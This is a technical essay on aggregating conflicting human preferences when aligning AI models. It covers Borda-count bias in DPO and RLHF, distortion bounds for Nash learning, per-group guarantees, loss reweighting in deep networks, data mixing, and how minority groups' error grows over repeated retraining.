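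In one example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. The rewards for short, medium and long summaries are 0, 1 and 4 for the first third, 4, 1 and 0 for the second, and 0, 1 and 0 for the last. The average reward is 1.33 for short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries win 50.3 percent of their comparisons, so DPO ranks them first despite their lower average reward.

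How much average reward the wrong ranking loses depends on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without a penalty, the model would always write medium summaries and lose a quarter of the achievable average reward. But the fitted score of a medium summary is only about 0.013 higher than the others', so if the starting model produces all three lengths equally often and the penalty has the same weight as the reward, DPO will leave the proportions nearly unchanged. The average reward is then only about 2 percent below that of the best model under the same penalty.

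Shirali and colleagues also use a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four possible answers as responses and estimated the rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people with no stated leaning. Borda count ranked one of the middle answers first, although each group ranked it second or third. The weighted average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons also changed the Borda winner. They report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys. These calculations use survey answers and involve no language model, and Shirali and colleagues chose the question for illustration.

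Shirali and colleagues' first remedy uses two comparisons from the same person to add an approximate correction to DPO's objective. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the error in pooled training as a variance term that depends on how widely preferences are spread. Two answers from one person give information about that spread, which single anonymous answers do not.

If every type of user judges every pair of responses, an exact method exists, but it uses only the comparisons on which all the types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person's odds of choosing A over B are e^d, where d is how much more utility they get from A than from B. The odds of independent choices multiply, so the odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B are e raised to the sum of everyone's utility gaps. In the 60/40 example, take panels of five, with three people who prefer A by 2 units and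 two who prefer B by 4. The sum is −2, so unanimous votes for B are about 7.4 times as common as unanimous votes for A, which correctly ranks B first. But only about one panel in 540 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that no training loss of this direct kind can use the other comparisons and still guarantee the right answer. A developer who wants to use all the data has to train a reward model for each type, which takes more compute and storage.

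*The Sign Estimator* (2025) also aims at average utility, but replaces the logistic loss with a classification loss that depends on which response most people choose, not on the size of the majority. This discards the margins that caused Borda count's error in the example with X, Y and Z. There the majority prefers Y to X and Z, and X to Z, which matches the order of average utility. The method needs no repeated answers, but it works only if the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility. This condition holds when utility gaps are spread symmetrically around the average, but fails in the 60/40 example.

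Ranking the responses correctly is enough when the developer applies no drift penalty, because the model then produces the top response. *The Sign Estimator* notes that a correct ranking is generally not enough with a penalty, because the sizes of the score gaps also matter. An exception is a reward that is a weighted sum of features of the response. Multiplying all the weights by the same number has the same effect as changing the strength of the penalty, so the developer needs only the ratios between the weights.

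### The worst case for average utility

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the loss of average utility can get. They measure it by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 2 means that for some population the method achieves half of what was possible. They put all utilities between 0 and 1, and suppose that a person chooses x over y with probability

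σ(β(u(x) − u(y)))

β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. (It is unrelated to the β in the proportional rule of Kim and colleagues.) At β = 0, everybody chooses at random. At β = 4.6, a person choosing between her favorite and least favorite responses picks her favorite 99 percent of the time.

If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

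even with infinitely many people. For large β this is about β/2. The table gives the bound for several values of β, along with the upper bound that Gölz and colleagues prove for RLHF without a limit on drift, which is the square of the first.

| β | Chance of choosing the best response over the worst | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a drift limit |
|---|---|---|---|
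| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The lower bound comes from a population in which the comparisons contain no information. Suppose β is 4.6. About 19 percent of people have utility 1 for one special response and 0 for the rest. Everyone else has utility 0 for the special response and 0.1 for each of the others. The few strong preferences exactly balance the many weak ones, so each response in a comparison is equally likely to be chosen. The special response has an average utility of 0.19 and the others 0.08, a ratio of about 2.3. No method can tell from the comparisons which response is special, and if there are many responses, a guess will almost certainly miss it. The bound rises as choices become more consistent, because people with strong and moderate preferences then both pick their favorite nearly every time.

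If each person makes several comparisons, a method that tracks individuals might do better. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the same bound still holds for any method that assigns at most an equal share of the probability to a response that loses to every other by majority vote. Both RLHF and Nash learning satisfy this condition.

Nash learning from human feedback replaces scores with a game. Each of two players picks a mixture, which assigns a probability to each response. A player's payoff is the chance that a response drawn from her mixture wins a comparison against one drawn from her opponent's, minus the chance that it loses. The developer trains the language model to play the equilibrium strategy, a mixture that no other mixture beats on average. If one response wins a majority against every other, the equilibrium is to produce it every time. If majorities form a cycle, where A beats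 B, B beats C and C beats A, the equilibrium mixes several responses. Without a drift limit, this is a voting rule that economists call maximal lotteries.

Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning has exactly the lowest distortion any method can guarantee. The equilibrium mixture wins at least half of its comparisons against every allowed mixture, including the one with the highest average utility. By enclosing the logistic curve between two straight lines, they turn this win rate into a bound on the ratio of the two mixtures' average utilities. The guarantee holds for any starting model, any limit on drift and any way of choosing the pairs to compare.

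For RLHF without a drift limit, the proof uses the straight-line step twice, so its upper bound on distortion is a multiple of β². Gölz and colleagues also show that the distortion is at least about β when β is large, which is about twice the optimum. The true value lies somewhere between these bounds.

Despite its guarantee, Nash learning also chooses A in the 60/40 example, because there are only two responses. When utilities are rescaled to β = 4, the majority gets 0.5 from A and the minority gets 1 from B. The average utility is then 0.4 for B and 0.3 for A, a ratio of 1.33, which is within the limit of 2.07 that the formula gives for β = 4. But the ratio depends on where the zero of utility lies, which the comparisons do not determine. If the majority gets 1 from A and 0.5 from B, its choices stay the same, but the averages become 0.7 for B and 0.6 for A, and the ratio falls to 1.17.

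The result about RLHF also applies to some public rankings of language models. Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, fits a single Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that its top-ranked model could therefore be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which can make this worse.

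### When the comparisons come from another distribution

The paper's most alarming bound is for RLHF with a limit on drift, where the distortion can grow exponentially with β. The proof uses three responses, a, b and c. Nearly everyone likes c best and gets a little value from a and none from b, while a tiny minority values only b. Comparisons between a and b are extremely rare, so their scores reflect how often each beats c. The majority almost never picks either over c, so the minority's few reliable votes for b are enough to give it a higher score than a.

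The starting model, however, almost never produces c, and the drift limit is too tight for training to change that, so training can only move probability between a and b, and it moves nearly all of it to b. At β = 10, a minority of 2 people in 10,000 is enough, and the average utility of a is then about 500 times that of b. At β = 4.6, the minority has to be about 3.5 percent, and a's average utility is about 6 times b's. Gölz and colleagues also show that if the developer chooses the two responses in a pair together, instead of drawing each independently, the distortion can be unlimited for any value of β.

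These examples require the responses in the comparisons to differ sharply from those the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers that question. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so the second is better read as a refinement than as a rebuttal. It studies RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme scores before the developer trains the language model on them. In the setting the paper treats as representative, the distortion grows in proportion to βB, apart from logarithmic factors. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the starting model's output. If some response is 100 times as common in one as in the other, B is at least ln 100, or about 4.6.

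When the distributions match, Oko and colleagues find that the distortion of RLHF is at most a constant times β, which is the same rate of growth as the optimum. A developer can meet this condition by drawing both responses in each comparison from the model she is about to train. The exponential result is therefore a reason for developers to be careful about reusing comparisons of other models' responses, and it is weaker evidence against RLHF in general.

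The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* claims that with matching distributions RLHF can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. The theorem supports a weaker claim. It compares RLHF, up to a constant, with the best guarantee available from comparisons, and at β = 4.6 that guarantee allows a model to achieve less than half of the best possible average utility. The theorem also covers RLHF with clipped scores, which differs slightly from training on unclipped scores.

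Both papers are about worst cases, but they consider different ones. Gölz and colleagues allow any combination of comparison data and starting model, while Oko and colleagues' favorable result requires the data and the model to match. Neither paper estimates how much average utility a typical reward model loses. That loss depends on how often a few people's strong preference conflicts with a mild preference held by most people, and on how strong preferences are relative to the noise in people's choices.

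Researchers also disagree about the typical case. Siththaranjan and colleagues generally expect Borda count and average utility to give the same ranking as long as disagreement does not vary much between responses. Shirali and colleagues respond that their examples are not contrived, citing the Pew surveys. Neither group bases its position on measurements of people's utilities for a deployed language model's responses. Ratings would be a better guide than comparisons because they contain at least some information about how much people care.

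### Distortion within each group

Distortion can be low for the whole population but high for some group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the measure to groups by comparing the average utility that a group gets from the trained model with what it would get from the best single mixture of responses for that group. A group that would do poorly under any model therefore does not count as badly served, which avoids the problem that maximin had with the speakers on bad phone lines.

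Their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), gives different users different mixtures. It requires knowing which groups each user belongs to, both in training and afterwards, perhaps from account settings. Giving each group its own model is easy if the groups do not overlap. But a woman over 60 who works from home belongs to three groups and can receive only one mixture, and training a separate model for every combination of groups would leave very little data for each.

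GLHF instead keeps one mixture for each group. For each user, it combines the mixtures of all her groups in a weighted average and shows her two responses. Her choice updates those mixtures and their weights. The final model averages over its states during training. Brodkey and colleagues prove that every group's distortion simultaneously approaches the optimal bound for a whole population. Having more groups adds little to the amount of data required, but each group's error shrinks with the square root of the number of its members who made comparisons. A group with 1 percent of the users therefore needs a total sample about 100 times as large as the whole population would for the same precision.

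The bound is the same as before because group labels might be unrelated to people's preferences. When they are related, the results can be much better. If all the members of a group share a favorite response and the drift limit allows the model to produce it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1, whatever the value of β. Serving different responses to different people can also beat every fixed mixture of responses. If half of the users want only one response and the other half want only another, any fixed mixture of the two has an average utility of one half, while a model that is given each user's group achieves 1.

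Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people scored four coffees. They set aside about 10 percent of the ratings to help choose the groups, which left 3,369 respondents. The groups were all respondents and five overlapping subgroups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The rescaled ratings served as utilities. Each respondent supplied one simulated comparison, always won by the coffee with the higher rating, with ties broken at random. The learning methods received only these comparisons, and the team measured their results on other respondents' ratings. The table gives the distortion of the worst-served group, averaged over many runs, for the coffee study and a parallel one on chatbot answers.

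| Method | Coffee | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A figure of 1.28 means that the worst-served group's own best mixture would have given it an average rating 28 percent higher. GLHF without groups, which uses the same procedure but treats everybody as a single group, did hardly better than Nash learning, so the gain came mostly from serving groups differently. Pouring the four coffees at random also served the worst-off group better than either method that learned a single mixture for everybody. Both of those methods raised the average rating for the whole population, but averaging lowered it for several groups here, even with Nash learning, which has the best possible guarantee for the population.

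The simulated choices in this test contained no noise, which corresponds to an infinite β. The theoretical bound is then infinite too, so the low distortions show how far typical results can be from the worst case. GLHF with groups had the lowest distortion of the trained methods at every noise level tested. At β = 4, its distortion for coffee was 1.09, compared with 1.27 for Nash learning. With very noisy choices (β ≤ 1), a version of GLHF that drew its pairs at random did slightly worse than serving every coffee equally often.

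In the study of chatbot answers, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six fixed answers to the question of why the sky is blue while playing sixteen personas. The team combined these ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents. Two of the answers were factually wrong, which partly explains why choosing at random did so badly. The ratings reflect one model's simulation of how people differ, so the study provides little evidence about how much real users differ.

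The coffee ratings come from real people, but Brodkey and colleagues had already seen the data when they chose the groups, which they did partly by judgment, including some whose preferences differed from the average. Four coffees are also a much simpler set of options than the possible answers to a prompt. Neither study trained a language model or tested RLHF.

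## When changing the weights changes the model

How much each group's loss should count matters in practice only if different weights produce different models, and sometimes they don't. For example, a recognizer that transcribed both accents perfectly would minimize pooled risk whether accent B supplied 10 percent of the recordings or 50 percent.

### How far the minimum moves

Suppose θ* minimizes the pooled risk Σ_k α_k R_k(θ), and a trainer moves a small weight ε from group 2 to group 1. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum too:

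Σ_k α_k ∇R_k(θ) + ε(∇R_1(θ) − ∇R_2(θ)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹(∇R_1 − ∇R_2)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the pooled risk at θ*. H measures how sharply the pooled risk curves upward around the minimum. If the curve is shallow, a small shift of weight moves the parameters a long way.

In the two-accent example, H is 2, and at θ = −0.8 the slopes of the risks are 0.4 for accent A and −3.6 for accent B. Moving weight from A to B changes θ at a rate of −(−3.6 − 0.4)/2 = 2 per unit of weight. Moving one percentage point raises θ from −0.80 to −0.78 and lowers accent B's risk by about 0.07.

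With two groups, the weighted gradients cancel at the minimum, so ∇R_1 and ∇R_2 either point in opposite directions or are both zero. If both are zero, each group's risk is at its minimum or another flat point, and a small shift of weight does not change the model. If they point in opposite directions, the shift lowers the risk of the group that gains weight and raises the other's.

The derivation assumes that H has an inverse. A large network can usually fit its training data equally well with many different parameter values, so H usually has no inverse. The parameters that training reaches then depend on their initial values and on how long training ran.

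### One question from two kinds of driver

Suppose users ask an assistant which side of the road to drive on. For 80 percent of them the correct answer is "keep right", and for the other 20 percent it is "keep left". If the prompt does not reveal the user's country, the model has to give everybody the same probability q of "keep right". Its average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, is

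−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.8. The loss is then 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. No larger network could improve on this, because both kinds of user type the same words. The shares pass straight into the model: if the minority supplied 30 percent of the data, q would be 0.7.

The answers users receive also depend on how the assistant chooses from its predicted probabilities. If it samples from them, a left-side driver gets the correct answer 20 percent of the time. If it always gives the likelier answer, every right-side driver gets the correct answer and no left-side driver does. Under that rule, a 51 percent majority gets the same answers as a 99 percent majority, so changing the weights changes the answers only if it changes which group is the majority.

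If the prompt names the country, the model can learn a separate probability for each kind of driver, so both losses can fall to zero regardless of each group's share of the data.

Many prompts only hint at which side of the road the user drives on. Suppose the user's spelling points to the correct side 90 percent of the time, and 20 of every 100 users drive on the left. Then 18 left-side drivers and 8 right-side drivers use the "left" spelling, so the likelier answer for that spelling is "keep left", and 90 percent of each group get the correct answer. If left-side drivers supply only 5 percent of the data, the same spelling comes from 4.5 of them and 9.5 right-side drivers. The likelier answer is then "keep right" for both spellings, and the hint no longer helps the minority. With a hint this reliable, the minority needs more than 10 percent of the data (or of the weight) to benefit from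 it.

### Networks that fit all their training data

Classifying photographs of cats and dogs is close to the case where the prompt names the country, since the picture usually determines the answer. A flexible network should then learn to give much the same answers whatever the weights. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* with an image classifier that is small by present standards. They trained it on 5,000 pictures of each animal for 1,000 epochs (passes over the data) and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256.

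Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs, but by the end this effect had disappeared. On average, 82 percent of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78 percent of models that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure is steadier because it uses majority votes over nine starting points, but changing the weights seems to have mattered no more than changing the random start.

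A toy classifier shows why the effect fades. Put one cat at x = −1 and one dog at x = +1, and let the model call an animal a dog if ax + b is positive. Give the dog a weight w and use the exponential loss, which is close to the logistic loss once the scores are large:

w·e^(−(a+b)) + e^(−(a−b))

For any given a, the best b is (ln w)/2, which puts the boundary between cats and dogs at x = −(ln w)/(2a). With w = 256 the boundary is at −0.55 when a = 5 and at −0.055 when a = 50. The loss keeps falling as a grows, so training keeps increasing a, and the boundary drifts back toward the midpoint between the two animals. The drift is slow because a grows only logarithmically with training time.

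An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss, stops *a* from growing and so preserves some of the weight's effect. Byrd and Lipton found that it did so in their networks too. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and does not penalize large parameters, did not preserve the effect. They also fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases. The models with the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually stop after 3 or 4, when the weights would still have an effect.

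In another test, 5 percent of the pictures had the wrong label. Weights still had little effect because the network memorized the wrong labels. The same could happen with the drivers. If every user words the question differently, a large network can memorize each user's answer and reach zero training loss without learning to tell the two kinds of driver apart. The weights then no longer affect the training optimum, but the conflict remains for every new user.

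Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found the same fading with group DRO, which minimizes the highest average training loss among labeled groups. They defined the groups by combining the correct label with a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, which places photographed birds on new backgrounds, most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, the task is to identify celebrities' hair color, and the data include few blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words are the misleading cue. The table gives the lowest test accuracy of any group, in percent.

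| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

In the first row, both methods fitted at least 99 percent of the training examples in every group. That left almost no training error to trade between groups, and on two of the datasets the results were nearly identical. The 17-point gap on Waterbirds does not fit this account, though some of it may be chance because the smallest group has so few pictures. When a strong penalty or early stopping kept the networks from fitting everything, the choice of objective made a difference of 12 to 79 points. The ERM columns show most clearly how a small data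 share hurts a group. On Waterbirds, early stopping cut the worst group's accuracy from 60.0 to 6.7 percent, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3 to 93.8.

Sagawa and colleagues also tried fixed weights, sampling every group equally often. With the best settings for each method, equal sampling raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA, but lowered it from 66.4% to 64.8% on MultiNLI, where training overemphasized the rare group. They also constructed a loss with several local minima for which maximin reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0. Neural network losses can also have several local minima, so the maximin model may not minimize any weighted sum of the groups' losses.

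Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a general version of the fading result that allows the weights to change during training, as they do in DRO. The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. Every training step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the weights affect only the multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one set of parameters reachable this way fits all the examples, so every weighting that drives the training loss to zero ends with those parameters. In a demonstration on six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one), ERM, importance weighting and group DRO reached the same parameters.

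They extended the result to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models, though practical networks may not. The theorems also assume that training runs to the end, although Zhai and colleagues cite benchmark studies in which reweighting brought no significant improvement over ERM even with early stopping. Sagawa's large gains therefore may not carry over to less artificial data.

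### Short training, penalties and few examples

If the toy recognizer has a separate setting for each accent, both risks can reach zero whatever the data shares. Both settings start at 0, a distance of 1 from their targets. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies accent A's remaining distance by 1 − 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.82 and accent B's by 1 − 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.98. After 20 steps, accent A's risk is below 0.001 and accent B's is 0.45. Accent B needs about 200 steps to reach the risk that accent A reaches in 20. With equal weights, both risks would be 0.015 after 20 steps. The weights don't change the final optimum, but they determine which accent is served better if the training budget runs out before the model reaches it.

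A penalty has a similar effect. If the trainer adds (μ/2)(θ_A² + θ_B²) to the pooled loss, group k's setting covers a fraction 2α_k/(2α_k + μ) of the distance to its target. With μ = 0.002, both risks stay below 0.0001. With μ = 0.2, accent A's risk is 0.01 and accent B's is 0.25. Zhai and colleagues prove a corresponding result for wide networks, where a penalty too weak to raise the training error noticeably leaves the model close to the one ERM would produce.

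*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) measured the delay in learning rare classes on four handwritten digits, two with 100 training images each and two with 10. Under ERM, the network told the two common digits apart by step 40, separated common from rare digits by step 150 and told the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it made all these distinctions by step 70.

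In their simplified model, if common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the slowest distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the fastest, which is 3.2 times for R = 10 and 10 times for R = 100. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of frequency cut this ratio to at most √2, about 1.4, for any R. The model uses squared loss and describes only how a network fits its training data. In the digit experiment, though, accuracy on new images of the rare digits also improved earlier with reweighting.

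Weights cannot make up for a lack of examples, as the calculation with 900 and 100 recordings showed. Byrd and Lipton found something similar when they deleted many of the training pictures of one animal. The network's predictions shifted toward the other animal, and weights chosen to compensate did not shift them back.

Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_k to each group's training loss before picking the worst group, where n_k is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This makes training focus more on small groups, whose training loss tends to understate their true risk. On Waterbirds, it raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

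### Language models and reward models

Predicting text is more like the drivers' question than the cat photographs. The same opening words have many reasonable continuations, so the loss on new text cannot reach zero. Each source's share of the data helps set the probabilities of those continuations. Training also stops well before the optimum. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a 2026 survey, defines the trained model as the one with the lowest risk for a given mixture, but notes that real pretraining only approximates it with finite compute and data.

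Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, show that the effect of a source's share of the training data depends on the length of training. They trained models of 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters on mixtures of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and a small, high-quality source of about 120 million tokens (Wikipedia articles or medical abstracts). Although they measured loss only on held-out text from the small source, the best share for that source was well below 100 percent on long runs, and it fell as the runs grew longer.

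The reason is that the model rereads the small source. If that source makes up half of the training tokens, the model reads it about twice in a run of 500 million tokens and about 34 times in a run of 8 billion. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work which found that up to around four passes are as useful as fresh text and that further passes help less and less. Beyond some point, giving a source more weight hurts performance on that source. This does not contradict the sensitivity formula, which concerns the true risk, whereas repetition lowers the loss on examples the model has already read.

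Developers often choose a mixture from short runs, and this effect can make those runs badly misleading. For the largest model, the best mixture in a run one sixteenth as long as the full run had a FineWeb share that was off by 0.85. Also shrinking both datasets by a factor of 16, so that the number of passes matched the full run, cut the error to 0.10. For the smallest model, this fix did worse than the ordinary short run. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) also reports that the importance of each source changes with the amount of training, and that an existing method for learning the weights during training gives unstable results.

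Weights also matter in fine-tuning. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) compared two ways of weighting the training data for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Weighting whole sequences and weighting single tokens preserved the model's general abilities about equally well, but token weights made it harder for the model to learn the school mathematics it was being fine-tuned for.

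Reward models that receive information about the user should resemble the assistant that knows the driver's country. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *PAFO* that several such models still predicted minority preferences much less accurately than majority ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons predicted correctly under three training methods on two benchmarks of personal preferences, Personal-LLM and DSP. PAFO trains a specialist reward model for each group, then trains one shared model to imitate the specialists.

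| Training | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Reweighted loss | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

A guess would be right half the time, so 31.5 percent suggests that the model was applying the majority's taste to the minority. On DSP, reweighting more than doubled that figure and lowered the majority's by 2.4 points. On Personal-LLM, both groups gained. Zhao and colleagues describe reweighting as tending to help minorities and hurt the majority, but this happened on only one of their two benchmarks. If both groups can gain, the ordinary model was not at the best trade-off between them, probably because it had failed to learn from its few minority examples.

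*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) applies a related idea to data selection. When training a reward model for one country's users, it discards any of their comparisons that a global reward model already agrees with, because shared preferences may not help train a model specific to the minority.

### Where the weights matter in practice

The weights matter most when people want different things and the model has no information that distinguishes them. Examples are a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons and a chatbot answering a contested question from a stranger. Information about the user can reduce the effect of the weights if there is enough data to learn how to use it, but making the model larger does not.

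The weights also matter when a model is too simple to fit every group well, such as a linear credit model that must use the same coefficients for two groups. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that reweighting a logistic regression made no significant difference when the outcome was equally common in both groups. When it was not, reweighting raised the rate of positive predictions for groups where the outcome was less common and lowered it for groups where it was more common. Larger models tend to respond less to loss weights, according to earlier research summarized in *Thumb on the Scale* (2025).

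Speech recognition is a mixed case. A recording reveals the speaker's accent, so a large recognizer could in principle serve every accent well. An accent's share of the data would then matter mainly through the number of examples and the length of training. This would explain why pooling the 19 African languages reduced accuracy so little, and perhaps why longer training helped Tigrinya but not Acholi.

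Image classifiers trained until they fit every example are the clearest case in which the weights don't affect the trained model. To protect a small group in this case, a developer has to collect more examples from it or regularize the model strongly enough for the weights to take effect.

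## Whether a small group's error grows from one retraining to the next

Data shares stay the same when a developer trains on a fixed dataset, but in a service that learns from its own users, the model's errors can change who supplies the next dataset. If a speech recognizer keeps misunderstanding speakers of accent B, some of them stop using it. The next dataset then contains fewer of their recordings, and the next model may serve the remaining accent B speakers even worse. Hashimoto and colleagues call this widening of the gap between groups "disparity amplification".

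The growth happens over rounds of retraining. In each round, a developer trains and releases a model, users stay or leave, and the developer collects data for the next run from whoever is there. Within one training run, the groups' shares of the data do not change, and extra training steps often help the small group, as they did in the toy recognizer with a separate setting for each accent.

### Leaving, arriving and retraining

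Let N_k(t) be the number of users from group k in round t, and θ_t the model they use. The retention function ν turns a group's risk into the fraction of its users who stay, and it falls as the risk rises. Another b_k new users from the group arrive each round. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the cycle with three steps:

1. Users leave and arrive: N_k(t+1) = N_k(t) · ν(R_k(θ_t)) + b_k
2. The data shares follow the user numbers: α_k(t+1) = N_k(t+1) / Σ_j N_j(t+1)
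3. The developer retrains: θ_{t+1} minimizes Σ_k α_k(t+1) R_k(θ)

Each user supplies one example per round. In the full model, the size of the dataset varies randomly around the expected number of users, but Hashimoto and colleagues assume unlimited data for the stability analysis. Any growth in error they find there comes from the objective, not from poor estimates due to small samples.

### When an equal split is unstable

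In the two-accent example, the best settings are −1 and +1 and the loss is squared distance. Now 100 new speakers of each accent also arrive every round, and a fraction ν(R) = e^(−R) of current speakers stay, so everybody stays if the risk is 0 and 37 percent stay if it is 1. When the accents have equal shares, the best setting is θ = 0 and both risks are 1. The number of speakers then stays constant from round to round if each accent has 100/(1 − e^(−1)), or about 158. This state is a fixed point that treats both accents alike.

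A fixed point is stable if small disturbances die out and unstable if they grow. Real user numbers always fluctuate a little, so an unstable equal split does not last. For K groups of equal size and equal risk R, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the fixed point is unstable when

ρ > K(1 − ν(R)) / |ν′(R)|

Here ν′ is the slope of the retention function, and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of G H⁻¹ Gᵀ, where the rows of G are the groups' gradients and H is the curvature matrix that also determines how far a shift in weights moves the model. So ρ measures how strongly a shift in data shares changes the groups' risks. The right-hand side is small when most users stay anyway and when departures respond sharply to risk.

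Rearranging the condition gives ν(R) + |ν′(R)|ρ/K > 1. The left side is the factor that multiplies a small gap between the groups' user numbers each round. The first term is the part of the gap that remains because users stay. The second is the part added because the retrained model suits the larger group better, so more of that group stays.

For the two accents, the gradients at θ = 0 are 2 and −2, and H is 2, so ρ is 4. This exceeds the right-hand side of the condition, which is 2(e − 1), or about 3.44, so the equal split is unstable. A small gap grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10, each round.

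The table covers 50 retrainings under the update equations, starting with 55 percent of users speaking accent A. Each row gives the risks of the model trained on that row's users.

| Retrainings | Users, accent A | Users, accent B | Accent B's share | Risk, accent A | Risk, accent B | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 142 | 45.0% | 0.81 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 177 | 142 | 44.5% | 0.79 | 1.23 | 0.99 |
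| 10 | 216 | 129 | 37.4% | 0.56 | 1.57 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 368 | 112 | 23.3% | 0.22 | 2.35 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 788 | 105 | 11.8% | 0.06 | 3.12 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 2,239 | 103 | 4.4% | 0.01 | 3.66 | 0.17 |

Accent B's risk triples even though the same number of new speakers of each accent arrive in every round. Its number of users falls only from 142 to 103, because newcomers keep replacing those who leave. Its share collapses mainly because speakers of accent A, whom the model serves better and better, rarely leave and so accumulate. If the loss were plain distance, the model would move to accent A's best setting at the first retraining, because any majority's best setting would minimize the average loss. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that no retention function can make the equal split stable with that loss.

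The average risk falls throughout. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* that overall accuracy can improve as the badly served group shrinks, because the group counts for less in the average. A developer who watched only average risk and total users would think the service was improving every round.

Maximin keeps θ at 0, where both accents lose the same fraction of users. The initial gap of 32 users then shrinks to 12 after one round and 4 after two, and each accent settles at 158 speakers. But the service ends up with 316 users instead of more than 2,300, and their average risk is 1 instead of 0.17. A utilitarian who counts only current users would prefer the lopsided service. The pooled risk excludes people who tried the service and gave up, because they no longer supply data, so it can't be used to decide whether she should count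 them too.

### What stops the growth

The result needs a conflict between the groups, since without one a shift in the shares would not change anybody's risk.

It also depends on why users leave. Suppose a fifth of all users leave each round for reasons unrelated to the recognizer, such as buying a phone that comes with a different one. Retention becomes 0.8e^(−R), the growth factor drops from 1.10 to 0.88, and the 55/45 split drifts back to equality. Ordinary turnover clears out the accumulated majority and lets the equal arrivals dominate the data. Strong conflict can have a similar effect. If the accents were farther apart, so that the risk at the equal split was 1.5 instead of 1, the factor would be 0.89, because most users of both accents would leave after one round. (A service that started out heavily lopsided would still tip over.)

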